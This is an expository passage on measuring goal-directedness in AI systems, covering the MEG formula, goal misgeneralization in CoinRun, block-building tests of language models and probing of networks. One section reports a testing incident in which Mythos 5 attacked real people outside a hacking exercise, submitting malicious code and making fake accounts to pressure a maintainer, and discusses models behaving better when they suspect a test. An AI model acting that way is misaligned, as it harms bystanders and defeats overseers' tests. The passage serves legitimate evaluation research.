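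For the grid networks and mice considered here, the predicted probability of action a in situation s is:

P(a | s) = exp(β × Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β × Q(s, b))

The sum runs over every available action b. Q is the utility that an action can be expected to lead to, and β is how strongly the system favours better actions. If β is 0, the predicted policy is random. If β is very large, the system nearly always takes the best action, and if β is negative it favours worse ones. MEG is then:

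MEG = max over β of E[ Σ (ln P(a | s) − ln(1/n)) ]

Here n is the number of available actions, so 1/n is the probability of each action if the choice is uniformly random. The sum covers all the system's decisions, and E is the average over what the system actually does. The result is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and moves towards it with probability 0.8. The utility function gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best value of β is ln 2, or about 0.69, because it predicts that the mouse will go the right way with probability 2/(2 + ½), which is exactly 0.8. The score is:

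0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.19 nats

Predicting 0.9 or 0.7 instead would give a score of only 0.15 or 0.17 nats. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, and one that moves at random scores 0.

With longer tasks, a computer finds β by trial and improvement:

1. Start with any value of β.
2. Calculate the policy it predicts, beginning with the last decision and working back, so that the value of each action reflects the decisions that follow it.
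3. Subtract the average utility of the predicted policy from the average utility that the system actually gets.
4. Raise β if the difference is positive, lower it if the difference is negative, and repeat from step 2 until the difference is close to zero.

The mouse's average utility is 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6. At β = 0, the predicted average is 0, so adding the difference between the actual and predicted averages to β gives 0.6. The predicted average is then 0.54, and repeating the step gives β values of about 0.66 and 0.68, approaching 0.69. If the experimenter doesn't know what the utility function might be, a second version of the algorithm adjusts the utility function along with β to find the pair that predicts best.

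The maximum score grows with the number of decisions and options. Suppose the grid network has two moves to reach a square one up and one to the right, in open space. Two of the 16 possible sequences succeed, so a network that always goes up and then right scores ln(16/2), or 2.08 nats (3 bits). If reaching the square one up and one to the left also counted as success, four sequences would succeed, and the same two moves would score only 1.39 nats. Success counts for less when it is easier to achieve by chance, as in other measures of optimization in bits.

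### A perfect score for the thermostat

Suppose an experimenter repeatedly sets the example room to 19.5 °C or 20.5 °C, equally often, and records whether the thermostat turns the boiler on or off. The utility is +1 if the temperature then moves towards 20 °C and −1 if it moves away. A faultless on-off thermostat always makes the right choice, so it scores ln 2, or 0.69 nats per choice, the same as the perfect mouse. Over ten choices it scores 6.9 nats, so its behaviour is 1,024 times as probable under the goal-based prediction as under chance. A boiler that is stuck on makes the right choice half the time and scores 0.

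So MEG distinguishes the thermostat from a boiler that ignores the temperature. It doesn't show that a goal predicts the thermostat's behavior better than a simple mechanical rule, because it compares the goal-based prediction only with chance. For the same reason, the definition doesn't exclude a marble in a bowl. If we treat the marble's movement to the left or right as a decision and reaching the bottom as the outcome, it always moves toward the bottom and also scores 0.69 nats. Dennett would presumably object that we can already predict this movement from gravity.

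*E. coli*, by contrast, scores almost nothing per move. In one band of the channel recordings described earlier, 52.3% of about 26,000 half-second moves went up the gradient. If we treat each move as a choice between up and down, the score is about 0.001 nats per move. The total over all the moves is about 27 nats, which would be overwhelming evidence against chance if the moves were independent, but successive moves tend to go the same way. We should therefore say whether a score is for one decision or for a whole record, because a long record can give strong evidence of a very weak tendency.

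### Experiments beside a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tried the algorithms on CliffWorld, a grid of 4 rows and 10 columns. The system starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, and the top-row squares between them are a cliff. On 30% of moves, wind pushes the system an extra square up. It gets +10 on the goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 anywhere else.

The first experiment replaced a growing share of the choices made by good policies with random ones. MEG for the real reward was 2.4 nats when 10% of the choices were random, 0.20 at 50% and almost zero at 90%. When the algorithm instead searched for a utility function using a small neural network, the corresponding scores were 26.1, 2.9 and 0.09.

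Scores should fall as behaviour becomes more random, but the difference between the two columns at 10% randomness is surprising. The utility function that the algorithm found predicted the behaviour far better than the reward that the policy was designed to earn. This means the utility function that best predicts a policy's behaviour isn't always the one it was designed to maximise. One likely reason is that the MEG formula gives serious mistakes a lower probability than minor ones, whereas random choices are just as likely beside a cliff as anywhere else.

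In the second experiment, they made the task easier by enlarging the goal region from one square to two, three and four in each direction, and calculated the best policy each time. MEG for the real reward was 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9 nats. They say it falls as the task gets easier, which is true overall, although it rises slightly at the last step. When the algorithm searched for a utility function instead, the score stayed between 32 and 36 nats. The best policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted it well. With one goal square, the search found a score of 34.3, below the 37.8 for the real reward, because it can miss the best utility function and so gives only a lower bound.

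### What can distort the score

The score depends most on the choice of variables. A utility function over a system's own actions can reward exactly the actions it takes, so every deterministic policy gets the maximum score and the triviality problem returns. This is why MacDermott and colleagues see little point in measuring how far a language model is directed at the text it produces. They instead measure goals over other variables, such as positions on the grid. But if the experimenter leaves out the variable that the system is pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low. They therefore treat MEG as a measure of the evidence that a set of variables provides for goal-directedness, so a low score doesn't show that the system has no goal.

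The experimenter also needs access to the environment, because the calculation depends on what other policies would have achieved, and a recording of what the system did doesn't include that. In large environments, the calculation may take too much computing to be practical.

Changed conditions can alter the score too. MEG measures how well a goal predicts behavior in the situations that the system actually meets, so two networks that differ only in their first move may get very different scores if that move takes one of them into a corridor where it has few real choices. A goal that predicts well in one setting may also fail in another. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that measuring the score after deliberate changes, as in the test by Kenton and colleagues, might separate true goals from ones that merely accompanied them, but they leave this to future work.

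Finally, the score doesn't distinguish pursuing an outcome from avoiding it. A mouse that goes to the cheese with probability 0.2 scores 0.19, the same as a mouse that goes there with probability 0.8, because the algorithm can use a negative β. With its wiring reversed, the thermostat makes the wrong choice every time and still scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues mention a simple remedy, which is to make the score negative whenever the system does worse than chance. This seems sensible whenever the candidate goal has a definite direction.

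### Missing cheese, black holes and finer goals

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score shows only how well a formal model fits the system. Several of their arguments use variations on the mouse example.

In one example, the grid contains no cheese, so nothing the mouse does can affect whether it gets any. MEG therefore gives every policy a score of 0, whether the mouse searches or wanders at random. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest score available, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. This doesn't seem to be a serious problem, because 0 is the score for chance, and a test on which no policy can beat chance provides no evidence either way. A more serious problem is that a hungry mouse might search the empty grid thoroughly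 and still score 0. The experimenter can avoid this by including runs with cheese. If there is cheese on half the runs and the mouse always goes to it, the score is about 0.35 nats per choice.

In another variation, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up inside it whichever way it goes. The score is again 0 if the outcome is just whether the mouse falls in. But if one route takes longer and the outcome includes the time of arrival, the mouse's choice affects the outcome, so the score can be positive. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the answer depends on how we set up the model. But reaching the hole and reaching it quickly are different candidate goals, so it isn't surprising that their scores differ.

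Their strongest argument is about how precisely we describe a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, food in general, or just something yellow. It may want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. We can add details indefinitely, and every version of the goal may fit what the mouse has done.

An experiment can distinguish some of these versions. Suppose a mouse has always gone to yellow cheese, so "cheese" and "something yellow" both score 0.69. The experimenter then puts white cheese at one end of the grid and yellow wax at the other, and the mouse goes to the wax 80% of the time. With the signed version of MEG, "something yellow" scores 0.19 and "cheese" scores −0.19. Without the sign, both would score 0.19, so their scores could not be used to tell them apart.

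But as with devaluation, there will always be finer descriptions to test, and some pairs of goals may never predict different behavior in practice. Dennett accepts this for simple systems. We could connect a thermostat's control mechanism to a water tank or a train, and it would regulate the water level or the speed, so little about the mechanism concerns heat. If we gave it a way to see people shivering, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy fuel, fewer and fewer interpretations would fit. He also accepts that two interpretations may do about equally well, and better than any others. In that case there is no further fact about which is correct, but it is still an objective fact that the two are tied.

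Rajcic and Søgaard also put a second mouse in the grid, competing for the same cheese. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, the other can't tell whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell without knowing its decision rule, and vice versa. The methods that can handle this become impractical as the number of possible decisions grows. This seriously limits their use for AI systems that work among people and other programs, but a quantity that is hard to calculate can still be objective. Rajcic and Søgaard don't oppose using such scores as practical tools if people state their assumptions and use them in suitable settings.

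### Relative to a frame, but not arbitrary

Abel and colleagues similarly conclude that whether a system counts as an agent depends on the observer's prior commitments, which they call a reference frame. For instance, whether a system is the source of its own actions can depend on which variables we include in a causal model, and one reasonable choice may identify an agent where another doesn't. The result of Kenton and colleagues' test depended on the choice of variables in this way for the mouse that could see its cheese.

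But a verdict can be relative to such choices without the choices being arbitrary. Motion, for example, is relative to a frame of reference. If a passenger walks at 5 kilometres an hour towards the back of a train travelling at 100, she is moving at 5 relative to the carriage and 95 relative to the ground. Both figures are matters of fact, and there is a good reason to use the first when working out how soon she will reach the buffet car. Similarly, two experimenters who agree on the mouse's options, the situations it meets and the utility function will both calculate 0.19 nats, even if they hold different views about mice.

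As with time spans, some choices of variables are plainly worse than others for a given purpose. If we measure goals over a system's own actions, a clockwork toy and a skilled chess program both get the maximum score, so we can't use the measurement to tell which of them is trying to win. We can also check a proposed goal on new data. A utility function that only lists a creature's past movements doesn't predict its later ones, while the goal "go to the cheese" still predicts where the creature will go when the cheese moves. Following Dennett, Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive or explanatory power might provide a principle for choosing frames, but they regard the question as open.

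Predictive power probably won't settle every choice. In the method of Orseau and colleagues, the starting probabilities depend on the observer. Someone who began with a 1% probability that the marker was an agent would raise it to about 90% after watching it go straight to the magenta balloon, while someone who began at 50% would be almost certain. They can still agree that those moves were about 940 times as probable under the agent hypothesis as under the device hypothesis, provided they are comparing the same two sets of goals and rules. If one of them adds a new kind of device that heads for any magenta object it sees, that figure will change, and they will need to watch the marker where the two hypotheses predict different moves.

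## Testing trained networks by changing their environment

If two goals recommend the same moves throughout training, no record of the training can show which one a network has learned. An experimenter has to create conditions in which the goals recommend different moves. This is fairly cheap with a trained network, because its environment is usually a program and the same network can run in it thousands of times. The test has four steps:

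1. Name the rival goals, including at least one that merely accompanied the intended goal in training.
2. Find conditions in which the rivals recommend different actions.
3. Measure separately the abilities that each goal requires, such as detecting the target and getting round walls.
4. Compare the network's choices with what a system with those abilities would do if it pursued each goal.

In the earlier example, a network always found the marked square in the top right-hand corner during training, so it may have learned to head for the corner instead of the square. To test this, the experimenter moves the square to the bottom left and starts the network in the centre, so that every useful move towards one target leads away from the other. Moving the square only one place to the left would be much less informative, because nearly all of the route would suit both goals. If the network goes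 to the corner in 36 out of 40 runs, it has learned to head for the corner. If it wanders and reaches neither target, it cannot navigate in the new conditions, and we learn little about its goal.

### Moving the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used this approach to demonstrate goal misgeneralization experimentally for the first time. In goal misgeneralization, a network keeps its abilities in new conditions but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which ended the level. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The network trained for 200 million time steps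 on 100,000 automatically generated levels, so it couldn't succeed by memorizing a few routes.

The experimenters then put the coin in random places. The network still handled the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the right-hand end.

A character running to the right will touch many coins by accident, so Langosco and colleagues calculated how often it would have touched the coin if the coin had been invisible. Their network did only slightly better than that. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, found that a network trained in this way got the coin in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. This advantage of 3.63 percentage points is about 8% of the 44.5 points by which the network could have beaten the baseline, and it may only show that the network was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

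More varied training largely fixed the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the network was much more likely to go for it in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the original result and found that spreading the coin over the rightmost 20% of the level in training was enough for the network to find it anywhere. A little variety wasn't enough in a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right-hand corner. Langosco and colleagues gradually enlarged the region where the cheese could appear, and the network kept using the location as a guide until the region was quite large.

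The coin experiment has a gap at the third step. It showed that the network could still handle obstacles, but not that it could detect a coin in an unfamiliar place. It may never have learned to, since running to the right had always been enough. The networks trained with some randomly placed coins show that this kind of network can learn to detect them, but not that this one had. Whether it could detect the coin hardly matters for predicting its behaviour, because a network that can't detect the coin can't be directed at it, but it does matter to a developer who wants to know what the training failed to teach.

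### Right, wall, colour or keys

The network might also have been heading for the wall at the end of the level, rather than just moving right. To test this, Langosco and colleagues replaced the wall with one that the character could pass through. A network heading for the wall should have stopped there or come back to it, but this one kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall.

During training, a second part of the network, called the critic, estimates how much reward is still to come, and these estimates guide changes to the part that chooses the moves. Although the reward was for the coin, the critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference to them. The part that chooses the moves went right. Anyone who ascribes a goal to "the network" should therefore say which part they mean.

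In another maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line. The test offered a red line and a yellow gem instead, so the network had to match either shape or colour. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 runs, leaving out those in which it had to cross the line to reach the gem. Because colour and shape had always appeared together in training, either choice was consistent with that training.

The most complicated example involved keys and chests. Opening a chest earned a reward and used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key helped the network earn more reward. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the network still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although only half of them could earn it a reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of the run trying to reach the pictures of keys at the top of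 the screen, which only showed how many it had already collected.

Langosco and colleagues used Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices to distinguish a wrong goal from a lack of ability. Their definition of goal misgeneralization requires a low reward in the new conditions and behaviour that the agent hypothesis predicts better than the device hypothesis. They tried the comparison on paths across a 20-by-20 grid. As before, lower numbers mean better predictions.

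| Behaviour | Device | Agent | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 20.8 | 5.7 | 99.99% |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 30 | 14.1 | 99.99% |
| Moves at random unless it meets a memorized route | 69 | 72 | 7% |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 30.5 | 10.5 | 99.99% |

The second system scores as highly as the fourth, even though it misses the intended goal. This is the right result, since a system that reliably goes to the wrong place is still goal-directed. A script generated these paths, so the table shows that the method works on clear cases, but not that it would classify real networks correctly. Langosco and colleagues say that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments.

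They also point out that goal misgeneralization doesn't require learned optimization. A network that runs right and jumps when something is in the way could produce the coin result without comparing any options.

### Correcting for ability

A system can also do badly at a task because it doesn't use the abilities it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that earlier measures, including MEG, mix up ability and pursuit. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as follows:

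GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result within the model's ability − random result)

A score of 1 means the model does as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means it does no better than random choice. A score above 1 would mean the experimenters had underestimated its abilities.

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of three blocks, which are 6, 8 and 10 centimetres high. The possible towers are 14, 16 and 18 centimetres high, so random choice gives 16 on average. The model can only estimate heights roughly, and based on its errors in a separate test where it only measures blocks, it should average 17.6. If it averages 17.2, its score is its gain over random choice divided by the expected gain, which is 1.2/1.6, or 0.75. Comparing it with a perfect builder would give 1.2/2, or 0.6, and part of the shortfall from 1 would be due to poor measurement.

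Everitt and colleagues used four tasks with three, four or five simulated blocks:

- *Information gathering.* Build the tallest two-block tower, using noisy measurements of the blocks.
- *Cognitive effort.* Given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers so that the shorter one is as tall as possible.
- *Plan and execute.* Work out the same division and then build it, with a 20% chance that a random action replaces the chosen one and a 20% chance of a distracting passage from Wikipedia.
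- *Combined.* Do all of this without being told the heights.

They tested each component separately, for instance by asking a model only to estimate one block's height. They then simulated a model that made errors of the same size but otherwise chose as well as it could, and used its result as the best result in the formula.

Measurements had a typical error of a tenth of the block's height, so one reading of each block would make a 9-centimetre block seem taller than a 10-centimetre one about 23% of the time. Averaging four readings of each would reduce this to about 7%. The models could take unlimited measurements, but every model took significantly fewer per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then, without taking any more, built a tower that wasn't the best available.

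The experiments, run in March and April 2025, covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, but both seemed to fall a little short on information gathering and the combined task. They scored very high on plan and execute despite some mistakes, because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4o scored lower because it built a specified arrangement almost perfectly when that was its only task, but was no better than the others at the full task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still fell short. These models are now several generations old, so the method is of more lasting interest than the rankings.

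The method assumes that a model understands how the components fit together, because otherwise a low score might reflect poor planning. The transcripts suggest that the models nearly always did understand, though some needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. The method also assumes that a model tries about as hard as it can on small tasks. A model that was careless on both the small tasks and the full task would get too high a score, because the experimenters would mistake its carelessness for a lack of ability. Longer conversations might also make models less accurate. But the Gemini models generally did better when the experimenters took them through the components one by one in a single long conversation than they did on the full task, so length doesn't fully explain their worse results on the full task.

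The models ranked similarly across the four tasks. The ranking also roughly matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling, except for the Gemini models. This is some evidence that the score reflects a general property of a model, but all the tasks involved blocks. The score only covers the goal in the prompt, so a low score may also mean that the model was pursuing something else. Developers often train models to keep answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times.

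### Replaying a testing incident

An experimenter testing a recent language model can vary facts in a text instead of the position of a coin. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was measuring the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the task as retrieving protected data, called the flag, from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and its actions affected real people and organizations. In the most severe case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. No harm resulted.

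Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as simulated. If it attacked only because of that mistake, it should have stopped once it had good evidence that they were real. If it acted mainly for another reason, such as to complete the task, the evidence should have made little difference.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident with simulated tools and no internet connection. During long tasks, a summary periodically replaces the record of a model's earlier work. They took the summary from just before the model submitted the code, removed wording that wrongly described real people as simulated, and added up to 16 clarifications. These included the following facts:

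- The model was working on the live public internet.
- The maintainer's account was older than the exercise, and the model had found it only through a coincidence of keywords.
- The maintainer was not an authorized target.
- The attack would have consequences for real people.
- The attack would not help the model reach the flag.

The model then continued for up to 50 turns. The experimenters did 25 runs at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs with all 16 clarifications. The experimenters counted preparing an attack as continuing it, so some of these runs may not have ended with a finished attack.

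The experimenters also asked the model direct questions about the same summaries. With about four clarifications, it answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. These questions serve the same purpose as testing a component separately in the block experiments. The model could work out from the summary that the attack was harmful, so a lack of ability doesn't explain why it continued. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in conditions where they said, when asked, that this would harm real people. The exception was Anthropic's later Opus 5.5, which didn't attack. The result depends somewhat on the question. When the experimenters asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and behavior was clear in just three models.

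An explicit order had much more effect than the facts. When the experimenters added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 continued in only 3 of 25 runs. The new section also repeated that the people were real and told the model to undo its earlier actions, so we can't attribute the whole change to the order.

The model's goal is harder to identify. Järviniemi and colleagues think its reasoning was probably biased towards completing the assigned task. When asked why it thought the maintainer was simulated, it often gave invalid reasons. For example, it cited a file for an AI coding assistant in the project, although many human programmers use such assistants. All the invalid reasons the researchers found supported the conclusion that let the attack go ahead. As an attack went on, the model also said more often that the maintainer was simulated and that attacking would help. New evidence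 doesn't seem to explain this increase. Another model reviewed the tool results from 25 runs and judged that they counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs and in favour of a link in only one. Anthropic found similarly biased reasoning in separate incidents involving its own tests, and a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task.

But the edited summary still listed further steps in the attack, alongside the statement that the attack wouldn't reach the flag. The model may have been following that plan, much as an animal acting from habit keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. Testing the model with a summary that omits those steps would help distinguish following a plan from pursuing the flag.

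### When low rates mean different things

To find out whether the incident was a one-off, Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 varied, simulated hacking exercises. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason stated in its reasoning when it didn't.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
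|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same rate, but probably for different reasons. GPT-5.5 might well attack if it were easier, while removing the practical barriers should affect Opus 5.5 less. Opus 4.8's 8% may also be too low, because the model reached the limit on how much text it could handle in 153 of its 200 runs. A model's stated reasons are weaker evidence than an experiment, so the next step should be to remove the barriers and run the exercises again.

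A model's suspicions about its situation also affect how we should interpret these rates. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may do things it wouldn't do to real people, which would make the test overstate the danger. The test could also understate the danger, because a model may behave better than usual if it suspects its conduct is being tested. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% rate is hard to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues left the model out of their main analysis of the replay for the same reason.

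In only 2% of runs, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its conduct, but when the experimenters asked afterwards, 45% of its answers identified the run as such a test. The newer Anthropic models attacked less and were much more likely to suspect a test. They could therefore have attacked less because their conduct was better, because they recognized tests better, or both.

This is the same problem as with the coin that was always at the end of the level. The goals "stay within the rules" and "stay within the rules when someone is testing" lead to the same actions in every test that the model recognizes. Arghal and colleagues note that good behaviour is also weaker evidence in more capable systems, because a system with other aims may find it useful to appear helpful.

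More realistic tests should help. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes test runs that models couldn't reliably tell from real use. Järviniemi and colleagues also recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model says it is in a simulation. That seems right, since Mythos 5 said it was in a simulation when the people involved were real.

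### What past behaviour leaves open

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove limits on how well anyone can predict what an agent will do in a new environment from its behaviour in others. They assume that a world model, an internal account of how the world works, guides the agent's behaviour. They then derive bounds on what the agent might do in the new environment, which behavioural data alone can't narrow.

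The mouse on the icy floor, which ends up on the side it chooses with probability 0.75, gives a simple illustration of why such limits exist. If it believes that the cheese is on the right with probability p, it expects to get the cheese by choosing right with probability:

0.75p + 0.25(1 − p) = 0.25 + 0.5p

We don't know p, but suppose we know that the mouse wants as much cheese as possible. If it always chooses right, p must be above 0.5, so it expects between 0.5 and 0.75 of a piece on average. We can then offer it a smaller piece that it is certain to get. It should accept 0.8 of a piece and refuse 0.4 for any p above 0.5. If we offer 0.6, it should accept if p is below 0.7 and refuse if p is above 0.7. We can't learn which is true from earlier runs on the ice, however many there are, but we can by making the offer, because the two beliefs then lead to different actions.

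So behavioural evidence can support firm predictions in some new environments but not in others. This is a practical problem because developers most want predictions for situations that are too dangerous or unusual to try out.

### Explanations that survive a pass

A network that heads for the marked square wherever the experimenter puts it, and does as well as its abilities allow, might still be using memorized responses. It can't have a separate stored answer for every layout, because there are too many. On a 7-by-7 grid with a fixed start and marked square, each of the other 47 squares can be open or blocked, which gives about 141 trillion layouts. A network that succeeds on a large random sample of layouts it has never met must be using something more general. It could be searching through possible routes or applying rules of thumb that suit most grids. To check for rules of thumb, the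 experimenter can look for layouts where the likely ones fail, such as a grid with a long dead end that points straight at the square.

Instruction-following is the main rival explanation for language models, because the block tasks and the hacking exercises both stated the goal in the prompt. If a new prompt makes the model pursue a different outcome just as well, the earlier goal belonged to the model and its prompt together, as the goal of 20 °C belonged to the thermostat and its dial setting. To find a goal that belongs to the model alone, the experimenter can remove or contradict the instruction and see whether any outcome persists across many different prompts. The three runs in which Mythos 5 attacked despite being ordered not to are only weak evidence of such a goal, because the summary contained conflicting statements, and in at least one of those runs the model's reasoning discussed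 the conflict.

A language model might also imitate people, producing the moves that a person with the goal would typically make in the human writing it learned from. To test this, the experimenter can create conditions in which the typical human move doesn't work. For example, the prompt could state that each block's first reading is exact and all later ones are random. Averaging repeated measurements, which helps in most such puzzles, would then make the estimates worse. A model that keeps averaging is probably reproducing a familiar pattern. If the model instead changes its method whenever the change serves the goal, it may still have learned to do so by imitation, but the system-property theory would count it as goal-directed because that theory leaves out history.

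## Looking inside networks for learned optimization

Behavioural tests often can't show whether a network that succeeds on new grids is searching through routes or applying rules of thumb. But experimenters can also record the network's activations (the numbers its units produce as it runs), change some of them and rerun the network on the same grid.

### An internal search for high-scoring options

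Most of this work starts from a definition by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through a set of options, such as outputs or plans, for ones that score highly on an objective the system explicitly represents. They call a trained network that does this a mesa-optimizer.

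On this definition, a system can serve a purpose without optimizing for it. The bottle cap that scored 10 bits keeps the water in, but it doesn't run a search. The optimizer was the person who searched through possible designs for one that would work. Of the four test cases, only the grid network might qualify. The marble doesn't compare anything. The thermostat's dial arguably represents an objective, but its switch has no options to rank. *E. coli* does try different directions, but it tries them by swimming, so the search happens in the water, not inside the cell. The definition is therefore much narrower than Flint's, which depends on where a system tends to end up.

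Hubinger and colleagues also distinguish the objective that a network uses in its search from its behavioural objective, the one an observer would infer from what it does. Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, but only in the trivial sense that some objective can be found to fit any behaviour. The researchers think it reasonable to assume that a network that uses an objective to select its actions will go on pursuing that objective in unfamiliar conditions, but they say it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for coherent goals.

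### Search or a large stock of rules

Simple tasks don't need search. A few rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and a table that stores a separate answer for every input is never an optimizer, however well it performs. Hubinger and colleagues expect search to become worthwhile as situations become more varied. They illustrate this with a toy model of how much optimization, in bits, each situation receives:

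(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose training can supply P = 1,000 bits of optimization, and uses f(x) = 400 of them to build a search that contributes x = 10 bits in each situation when the network runs. With N = 10 situations, using all 1,000 bits for rules gives each situation 100 bits, while building the search gives 60 bits from rules and 10 from search, or 70. With N = 100, rules alone give each situation 10 bits, while building the search gives 6 + 10, or 16. This calculation is based on the assumption that each situation needs completely different rules, so it probably exaggerates the advantage of search.

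Training that favours short descriptions could have a similar effect. A list of every turn in a long maze may take up more space than a general method for solving mazes, so training might produce the general method even if it used only one maze. Training that favours speed should have the opposite effect, because searching takes time whenever the network runs.

In practice, there is no sharp line between search and rules. A typical network that moves through a grid scores each of the four moves and favours the highest, so on a lenient definition every such network is an optimizer because it compares options. But the scores may be stored preferences for the current square, made without predicting where a move leads. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter definition, in which search means generating several complete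 or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the plan with the highest value. A plan is a sequence of future actions, so a network that recalls a memorized route has a plan without having searched for it.

An experimenter can test whether a network searches by looking for rejected alternatives, predictions of where each one leads, and a value that decides between them. Better performance with extra computing time is a less reliable sign. Extra time should help a network that searches and make no difference to one that looks up answers, but it would also help a network that starts with a rough route and gradually improves it by following rules.

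### From reading a goal to replacing it

Suppose an engineer opens an unfamiliar thermostat and finds a small wheel inside. Across many houses, the wheel's position predicts the temperature at which the room settles. The engineer can decode the target from the wheel, but the wheel might only be a display. Turning it and seeing the boiler's output change would be stronger evidence that the wheel sets the target, because it would show that the wheel affects what the system does. However, turning a fuel valve would also change the boiler's output, so the wheel could be a valve instead.

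The strongest evidence would come from setting the wheel to 17 °C and finding that the house stays near 17 °C in mild weather, in cold weather and with a window open. The rest of the system would be working competently towards the new value, so the wheel must specify the goal. The thermostat still doesn't search, so evidence that a system represents a goal doesn't show that it searches.

The equivalent test for a grid network is to edit whatever seems to represent the marked square's position, put a wall in the way, and see whether the network goes round the wall to the new position. If it reaches that position in 45 of 50 runs, but in only 3 of 50 after a random edit of the same size, the targeted edit has probably replaced its goal. An edit that only made the network move right would leave it stuck against the wall.

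Researchers usually decode information with a probe, a small model trained to read a given piece of information from a network's activations. A probe can succeed even when the network hasn't computed that information, because the probe may compute it from raw information about the input. Experimenters should therefore compare it with a probe given only the input. The network may also carry information that it never uses, and the only way to check that is to change the relevant activations and see whether the output changes.

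### A language model's map of the grid

Arghal and colleagues combined probes with behavioural tests of GPT-OSS-20B, the language model that navigated text grids. They first changed the grids without changing their difficulty, by reflecting them, rotating them, exchanging rows and columns, or swapping the start and the goal. Across 300 pairs of grids, none of these changes made a statistically significant difference to the model's performance, so its performance didn't seem to depend on incidental features such as which side the goal was on.

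Keys did influence the model. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the experimenters removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves brought it closer to the key, compared with about half expected from random moves in open space. On other grids, where two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, an association from training was interfering with its pursuit of the goal in the prompt.

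They then recorded the model's activations just before it began its written reasoning, and again before it gave its move. A probe took these activations and the coordinates of one square, and predicted whether the square held the model's marker, the goal, a wall or open space. Repeating this for every square produced a map. A small two-layer probe was right about 75% of the time with activations from before the reasoning and 60% with those from after it. On 11-by-11 grids its accuracy was 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe, which can only add up weighted inputs.

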